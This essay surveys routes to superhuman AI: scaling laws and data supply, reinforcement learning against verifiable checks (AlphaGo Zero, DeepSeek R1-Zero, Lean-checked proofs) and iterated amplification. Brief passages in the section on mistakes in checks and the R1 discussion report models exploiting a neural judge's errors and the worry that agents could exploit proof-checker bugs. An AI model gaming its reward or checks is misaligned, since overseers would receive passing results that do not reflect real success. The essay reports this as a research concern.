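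In principle, the sources could have achieved the results of all three routes as a group, by voting, asking the right specialist or talking to each other. The model does this for millions of people who will never meet, which is enough to exceed each of them, and most teams in breadth. But a superintelligence also has to outperform large, well-organised groups of experts, who can already pool their knowledge and correct each other's mistakes.

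### The case for scale

Language models are already much better than people at predicting the next word, the task they learn in pretraining. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that compared models' predictions with the time people took to read each word. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched human readers better. Since then, further improvements have made the match worse, because the models predict words that surprise people.

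Oh and Linzen attribute language models' advantage over people in predicting text to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than most readers to predict that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" continues with "Tupelo". It can also use the exact words from many pages earlier in a text. These advantages are reason to expect a model to have more breadth than any individual, but a model that predicts a sentence about medicine better than a doctor is not necessarily better at treating patients.

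The main quantitative argument for continuing is that prediction has improved in a regular way as developers added parameters and text. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, of which the most widely used has the form

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the model's average loss when it predicts the next token.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens.
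- $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283 and $\beta$ at 0.435 for models of up to 600 million parameters. With these values, halving the part of the loss that depends on size takes nearly twelve times as many parameters, and halving the part that depends on text takes about five times as much text. Progress is predictable but takes much more computation at each step, so the argument depends on how fast computing power grows.

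Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times |

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Over ten years, tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Developers could use the extra compute to train larger models or run many more copies of existing ones.

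The hardware part of this estimate is fairly well supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the first two factors in the table would suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that if this growth continues to 2030, models could be trained with roughly 3,000 times as much computing power as when the report came out.

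Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that it grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations they tested and others from the literature explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as computing power grows. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design in a small experiment and 26 times less in one about 30 times larger. The three factors are therefore not independent, and algorithmic progress would probably slow if developers stopped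 building larger models.

Some of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than most algorithmic improvements of recent years. If so, effective compute partly measures how well developers choose and prepare text, and its growth depends on having good text.

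We also can't predict from a lower loss which abilities a model will gain. Genewein and colleagues regard this as the main uncertainty about scaling, and think pretraining larger transformers will not by itself produce even human-level AI. Recent progress supports their view. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, so much of the recent improvement did not come from imitating people.

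OpenAI's choices support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI spent more on the training that follows pretraining instead of making the model larger.

### The supply of human text

Imitating people at a larger scale also requires more human writing. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text that is good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It forecasts that developers will be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they train models on more text than is efficient for their size. Genewein and colleagues still relied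 on this forecast in 2026.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If both grow at the same rate, a fivefold yearly increase in computing power means about 2.2 times as much text each year. A developer who started with 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, would reach 300 trillion in less than four years.

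Using the same text several times helps, but only up to a point. Qin and colleagues extended the scaling law by replacing $D$ with $D + \eta D'$, where $D'$ is the amount of repeated or paraphrased text and $\eta$ is the value of one such token compared with a fresh one. They found that

$$\eta = \frac{R^*}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right)$$

where $r$ is the amount of extra text divided by the amount of fresh text. $R^*$ is the most that the extra text can ever be worth, as a multiple of the fresh text. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their estimates put $R^*$ at about 4 for repeated text. Four additional passes would then be worth about 2.5 passes through new text, and no number of repetitions could be worth more than 4.

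Larger models benefit less from repetition. Extending the formula to 7 billion parameters lowers the limit to about 1.5, although Qin and colleagues did not train models of that size. Their estimates also suggest that paraphrasing is ineffective for such models, but they used a fairly weak model to write the paraphrases. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens allows for some repetition, so if repeated text is worth less to large models, their usable supply is smaller than that.

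Too much repetition can even make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters began to deteriorate after enough passes through the same 200 million tokens, because they learned the peculiarities of that text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found the same problem and recommended using additional computing power for a larger model instead. They reduced the penalty for repetition by about 70% with strong weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training. Better training methods can therefore get more out of a limited supply of text. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a language model reads, so much larger gains might be possible.

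Developers are also looking for human writing outside the open web. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, describes orders for 1,000 to a million printed books from before 2022, when AI-generated text was still rare. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article on the same trade, reports that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. But a million books of 100,000 words each contain only about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 3's training data. The purchases therefore make more sense if developers want carefully edited text rather than a large amount of it.

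The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national data sets for AI by 2028. Access to existing text also increasingly comes with conditions, according to *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026). Video is another source of human behaviour to imitate, and Lorica mentions one company that used more than a million hours of it to train robots.

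Many developers now add model-written text to their training data, but it is disputed whether a system can learn anything new from it. Developers also pay for new data, and Anson Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. More computing power can produce more data from these environments even when the supply of human text does not grow, and a model that learns from this data is no longer only imitating people.

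## The view that search against a reliable check does it

If builders can write a test that right answers pass and wrong answers fail, a machine can produce candidates until one passes. Unlike imitation, this works even where people haven't already produced good answers, so the machine may find one that no builder could have thought of. Ashby made this argument about selection in 1956, but he also saw that blind search takes far too long for most problems. Later researchers shortened the search by training the system on the results of its own searches, so that the next one starts from better guesses.

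### Checking and producing

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding the smaller one, 83, by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but confirming that the answer is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it grows with the size of the problem. If the product has 600 digits and the primes are well chosen, a computer can still do the multiplication instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to find the factors. Whether such gaps are unavoidable is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still open. They are common in mathematics and programming, where a proof or a program can take years to find and minutes to check.

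Suppose a solver gets a hard problem right with probability $p$ on each independent try. With a perfect check, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A solver that is right once in 100 tries succeeds 99.3% of the time if it gets 500 tries. Without a reliable check, nobody would know which of the 500 answers to use.

How well search works depends heavily on how reliable the check is. Suppose the solver is right once in 100 tries, and the check passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 tries, the check accepts about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. On a harder problem, where the solver is right once in 10,000 tries, 99% of the accepted answers are wrong, so harder problems need more reliable checks.

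Harder problems need more tries. A solver that is right once in a million tries needs about 4.6 million of them for a 99% chance of success, and many interesting problems are much harder than that. Repetition alone soon becomes impractical, so the solver has to improve as it searches.

### Programs that learn from their own searches

Samuel's checkers program already did this in a simple way. According to Samuel's 1959 account, it adjusted its scoring weights so that its immediate score for a position came closer to the score it got by looking several moves ahead. Wiener had described the program differently, as fitting its weights to the results of past games. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM went further with TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of the chance of winning towards the estimate it made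 one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. It came close to the level of the best human players.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the general scheme expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "expert" is a slow search that looks many moves ahead. The "apprentice" is a fast neural network that learns to predict what the search would choose. The trained network then guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and the apprentice learns from it again.

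They tested the scheme on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A network trained on the choices of a plain search won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. With the network added, the search won 97% of its games against the plain version. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. Starting with no knowledge of good play, the full procedure eventually produced a player that beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

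How much the system improves each round depends on how much better the search plays than the network that guides it, and on how much of this improvement the next network learns. If either falls to zero, the system stops improving.

### AlphaGo Zero step by step

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained without any human games. It began with random play and repeated the following steps:

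1. **Network.** A neural network with weights $\theta$ looks at a board position $s$ and produces two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The first, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, $v$, estimates who will win.
2. **Tree search.** Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. In each one it prefers moves that have led to good positions so far, moves that the network considers likely, and moves that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates its averages for all the moves that led there.
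3. **Improved move distribution.** The program counts how often the simulations chose each move and turns the counts into new probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These usually favour much stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$ does.
4. **Result.** The program plays both sides by picking moves from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends. The rules of Go then determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
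5. **Training.** An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the network for misjudging who would win. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the weights small, with a constant $c$ setting its strength.

The improved network then guides the search in the next games. For example, if the network gives a move a 10% chance and the search chooses it 60% of the time, training pushes the network towards 60%. The next search can start from that better guess and spend its simulations on the moves that follow.

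After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 4,858 |
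| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten the European champion, and search added 2,130 points. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human player.

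Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts by predicting their moves. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard human corner sequences, and later played previously unknown variations more often than those sequences.

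### From one game to several

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a slightly more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

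Four hours understates the computation involved, because the team used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. It also trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy trained on chess could not play Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, but each player it produced could play only one game, like Deep Blue.

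Board games also have properties that few other tasks share. The program knows the rules exactly, so it can simulate the consequences of any move. Playing a game takes very little time or computing power, and the result is always clear. Self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, because the opponent improves together with the learner. The case for extending this approach beyond board games depends on finding or building other tasks with similar enough properties.

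### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test suites are the nearest equivalent for language models. The most influential public demonstration was R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what it could discover.

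According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A simple program then compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the submitted code on test cases. It gave a further reward for the required format and took no account of how the model had reasoned. The training algorithm compared each answer with the others to the same question:

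$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

- $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $G$ is the number of answers, here 16.
- $\text{std}$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ.
- $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the answers are right.

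If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a certain kind of question once in 100 tries will produce at least one right answer in about 15% of groups of 16, which is enough to start improving. Pretraining matters so much here because a model that never solves a question can't learn from it. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because every game has a winner, whereas random text practically never contains a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

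R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the final score as 71.0%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score from 77.9% to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. During training, the model's answers became longer, and it more often reconsidered its steps and tried alternatives.

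R1-Zero was given no demonstrations of this behaviour during reinforcement learning, but its pretraining data probably included some. Its developers noted that the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers therefore dispute whether such reinforcement learning adds ability or mostly makes a model use what it already has.

The developers avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's errors. For their finished model, R1, they used judges for tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to the same problem. They concluded that machines could surpass people at any task that "can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however complex it is for people. They left open how to make progress on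 tasks without such a verifier.

The method also seems to need a capable starting model. The *Brief analysis* reports that small models did better when they learned from the large model's solutions than when they went through the same reinforcement learning. This is probably because small models find good solutions too rarely by themselves, but can learn them by imitation once a large model has found them.

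R1 had barely been trained on software engineering, since checking each attempt took too long. By 2026 developers were training models on complete software engineering tasks in sandboxes and similar environments, as the K2 Team did with K2-Horizon. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe data from such environments as data the model gets by trial and error. They see it as one way for models to keep improving once their human supervisors can no longer tell them much.

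### Mathematical results in 2026

The companies with the strongest models do not publish their training methods in comparable detail, so the best evidence of how far this approach can go is what those models have produced. Mathematics is the clearest case because it has an excellent check. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in the programming language Lean, in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to verify every step.

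The human contribution varies greatly between results. It was smallest in a collection of 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), most of them came from a single prompt. People chose the questions, and the model did nearly all the rest. Genewein and colleagues note that many of the collection's manuscripts came with Lean proofs.

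The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture took a longer search. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. People built the system and set the problem, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had stated years before. The proof passed Lean's check, and Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also worked through and understood it.

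People contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for more than a century. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly one half. These zeros determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. In October 2026, AI had already proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in which some fixed number below 1 replaces one half. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof, which was unusual for recent AI proofs.

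Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after working on it for months with the company's model Claude. By his account, he chose the general approach and found a simpler setting in which two of its ideas worked together. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, including steps that astonished him and mathematics he had not mastered. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code.

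The code is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. It took volunteers about a day to verify it. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
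- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on university servers. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the check covered all 175,187 files and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He has also been writing a guide to the proof for human readers. The second draft was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen steps without proving them.

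This example shows that checking a proof can be easier than producing one. People who could not have found the proof, and had not understood it, established within a day that it was right. It is a less clear example of the view that builders need only recognise a good result, because an expert steered the search for months and we do not know whether Claude would have found the proof without him.

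*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test, which makes it harder to suspect, as one could with earlier results, that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

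That is a good answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking, at least within mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about other testable tasks. A proof checker is fast and costs almost nothing to run, so one can use it as often as one likes. Testing a new drug, or a new way to train large models, can take months and cost millions, so a system gets far fewer tries.

### Mistakes in the check itself

In the example with the imperfect check, wrong answers passed at random. An imperfect check is a bigger problem when the system learns from it. If any kind of wrong answer passes reliably, training will make that kind more common, and a powerful search may find flaws in the check that a weak one would never come across.

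Even proof checkers have flaws. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how AI models became very good at finding them that year. After years with very few serious bugs, Lean's kernel and other checkers saw a short spike of discoveries. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

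Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write independent checkers, since a false proof is unlikely to fool all of them. There are now 36. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, that comes with a mathematical proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Volunteers used it on the Riemann proof a few weeks later. The remaining weak point is the statement of the theorem. A checker can confirm that the code proves the stated theorem, but people still have to make sure that it is the theorem they wanted to prove.

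For other tasks, this last problem is much harder. A test suite covers only some of the ways people will use a program, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Few goals outside mathematics can be stated as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis.

### The search for high-ranking elliptic curves

A good check does not guarantee success either. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high. A computer can easily confirm that a list of points on a curve is independent, so anyone who finds a curve of record rank can prove the record.

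Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, described the search in November 2026. The record rank had stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised it to 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, which they found using Claude. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, Claude took only days to beat a record that people had spent years on. Since then, the amateur number theorist Samuel Li and others have searched about $10^{19}$ curves and found three of rank at least 32.

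That is one success in about three billion billion curves. All the new records rely on a technique that Elkies developed in 2006, when he found a surface that yields high-ranking curves when sliced in the right way. Li has since found several more such surfaces, but neither people nor machines have found a method for reaching ever higher ranks. Blair Butler, one of the discoverers of a rank-32 curve, thinks that settling whether ranks have a limit would take "some kind of genuine new idea".

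The search had a reliable check and an enormous number of tries, but it lacked a better way of producing candidates, and more computing power could not make up for that. This does not show a general limit on AI, since the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released the day after the column appeared, does contain new ideas. The two cases suggest that a check is most useful when the system proposing candidates already has some chance of finding the right kind of idea.

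### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that researchers should look for checks outside mathematics and games. They think AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human data, and that most further progress will come from systems that act in the world and learn from the consequences.

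Silver and Sutton's main objection to human judges is that people can reward only what they recognise as good. If a system proposes an unfamiliar plan that would work, but an expert thinks it would fail, training will discourage the plan. They want rewards to come from what actually happens. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over several months, and a system that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

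This requires more than a reward signal. The systems would also need to pursue goals over months or years instead of single conversations, act through tools and instruments as well as text, learn continuously, and plan in ways that do not simply copy human reasoning. Simulations can provide some of the experience they need with few resources. Genewein and colleagues likewise think that when human text runs short, data that systems generate by acting in simulations and the real world might replace it relatively smoothly.

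A measurement is rarely the thing people want. Exercise can lower someone's resting heart rate, but so can a drug with bad side effects. Silver and Sutton propose that the system learn which measurements to pay attention to from users' feedback on the overall result. This would correct some mistakes, but it brings back a human judge, who now rates consequences rather than proposals. Real consequences also take time to observe. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days, while a single trial of a health plan might take three months.

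### Open-endedness

A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as the model improves. In R1-Zero's training, the model learns no more from a question it answers correctly 16 times out of 16 than from one it always gets wrong. In Go, the opponent improves along with the system, so the games stay challenging. In other domains, something has to keep supplying new tasks that are difficult but not impossible.

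Researchers on open-endedness regard this as the main missing piece. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system from the point of view of an observer who watches what it produces and tries to predict what will come next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the item produced at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable:

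$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here $t < t' < T < T'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The first condition requires that for any item there is a later one, at time $T'$, that is harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far. The second requires that seeing more of the output makes later items easier to predict. A machine that prints the same page forever fails the first condition, and a television showing static fails the second, because watching static doesn't make anyone better at predicting it.

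By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended within Go, because it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because its output would eventually stop surprising an observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a language model's knowledge of what people find interesting to guide an endless search for new tasks and solutions.

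Such a system needs a way to generate tasks, a way to evaluate the results, and a standard for what is worth exploring. The standard is the hardest to supply, because there are infinitely many true theorems and a proof checker accepts dull ones as readily as important ones. Whether a result counts as novel and learnable also depends on the observer. A proof of 17 million lines is novel to a human reader, but it becomes learnable only when somebody works out how to explain it.

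## The view that many limited workers can add up to a stronger one

No single engineer could design an airliner, but a company of several thousand can. If a group can be much more capable than its members, builders might be able to make a system more capable than themselves by combining many workers that are not. The workers could all be copies of one AI model, and the builders could then train a single model to do directly what the group does slowly.

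### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this for questions that have no reliable check. One of his examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. People may judge such designs badly, and seeing how one works in practice takes about ten years. But a person can split the question into parts: how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. They can then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and so on.

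Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person $H$ trains a model $X$ as follows:

1. Start with a model $X$ that answers at random.
2. Pick a question $Q$.
3. $H$ asks a subquestion that would help with $Q$, and a copy of $X$ answers it. $H$ repeats this a fixed number of times, taking the earlier answers into account.
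4. $H$ combines what the copies said into an answer $A$.
5. Train $X$ to give the answer $A$ when it receives the question $Q$.
6. Go back to step 2 with the improved $X$.

At first the copies are useless, so $X$ learns only what $H$ can answer alone. $H$ can then use those simple answers to work out slightly harder ones, which $X$ learns too. The group doesn't have to be efficient, since $X$ can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

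AlphaZero runs the same loop in a game, with a tree search in place of the person. But AlphaZero learns from who won, which the rules of the game determine, while amplification has no outside result to learn from. Its only standard is the way $H$ divides questions and combines answers, so if $H$ does this badly, $X$ learns to do it badly.

### The tree of consultations

Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that each new model answered exactly as the previous group did. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\text{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers questions with access to a model $M$. Starting from a useless model $M_0$, the loop would produce

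$$M_1=\text{Amp}(M_0),\quad M_2=\text{Amp}(M_1),\quad M_3=\text{Amp}(M_2),\ \dots$$

$M_1$ is as good as one person working alone, and $M_2$ is as good as a person who can consult others working alone. If everyone consults ten others, $M_3$ corresponds to 111 people and $M_7$ to 1,111,111. Christiano called the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because every branch of the tree of consultations is another copy of the whole tree.

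Each person in the tree might have only an hour and see only the question they received. HCH can solve problems that would defeat any one of them only if hard questions break into parts that each worker can handle. Long calculations clearly break down this way, but it is much less clear that original research does, because a mathematician may need months with a problem before knowing which smaller question would help. A worker could delegate the choice of subquestions or ask for a summary of a whole field, but nobody knows whether that would replace months of study.

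Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But the trained model $X$ does not have to work that way, because the tree only supplies training examples. $X$ may find a quite different method that gives the same answers.

### Tests of the idea

The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic tasks. One was to find where an item ends up after a fixed rule rearranges a set of 64 items many times. Following an item through 32 rearrangements can be split into two questions: where the item is after 16, and where an item starting from that place would be after another 16. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a network. A short program served as $H$, and a second neural network learned to imitate it so that the program had to answer fewer requests.

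$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice as much computation per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the task. So the loop can be stable, and a model can need far fewer examples of how to divide problems than of their solutions. But Christiano and colleagues chose tasks they already knew how to divide, and they acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can do this for real problems.

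The nonprofit Ought studied that question with human volunteers, under the name factored cognition. In an experiment it described in 2020, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some false claims, because at least one step in the argument for each looked implausible. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

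OpenAI researchers had more success in 2021 with a task that divides naturally. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries until only one was left. People could help train each stage without reading the whole book. The final summaries were usually sensible but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

### How errors add up

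Dividing a task into many steps also creates many chances to fail. If each step goes right 99% of the time and nobody checks the work, the chance that 1,000 steps all go right is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. For an even chance of success, a worker could make only one error in about 1,400 steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by voting at every step. Several calls to a model attempt the same step, and the system accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), a task of $s$ steps succeeds with probability

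$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

This assumes that the votes are independent. For workers that are right 99% of the time, it gives:

| Lead required ($k$) | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 90% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 98.9% |

Requiring a lead of four votes costs only about four times as much as not voting, but voting after each step is essential. If each worker completed 1,000 steps before the vote, entirely correct answers would be so rare that the whole job would cost roughly 20,000 times as much.

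The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of 2025, working alone and without tools, usually failed with more than five or six disks (31 or 63 moves). Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system accepted a move only when it led by three votes, and it threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

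Few tasks have all the properties that made this possible. Someone already knew a strategy, so no worker needed an original idea. Each step was simple enough that the right answer was more common than any wrong one, and a worker could do the step without knowing the history of the task. A program could tell whether two answers were the same. Processing tax returns has some of these properties, but proving a new theorem has almost none, because nobody knows the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight and tested only execution. They have begun to let models choose how to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

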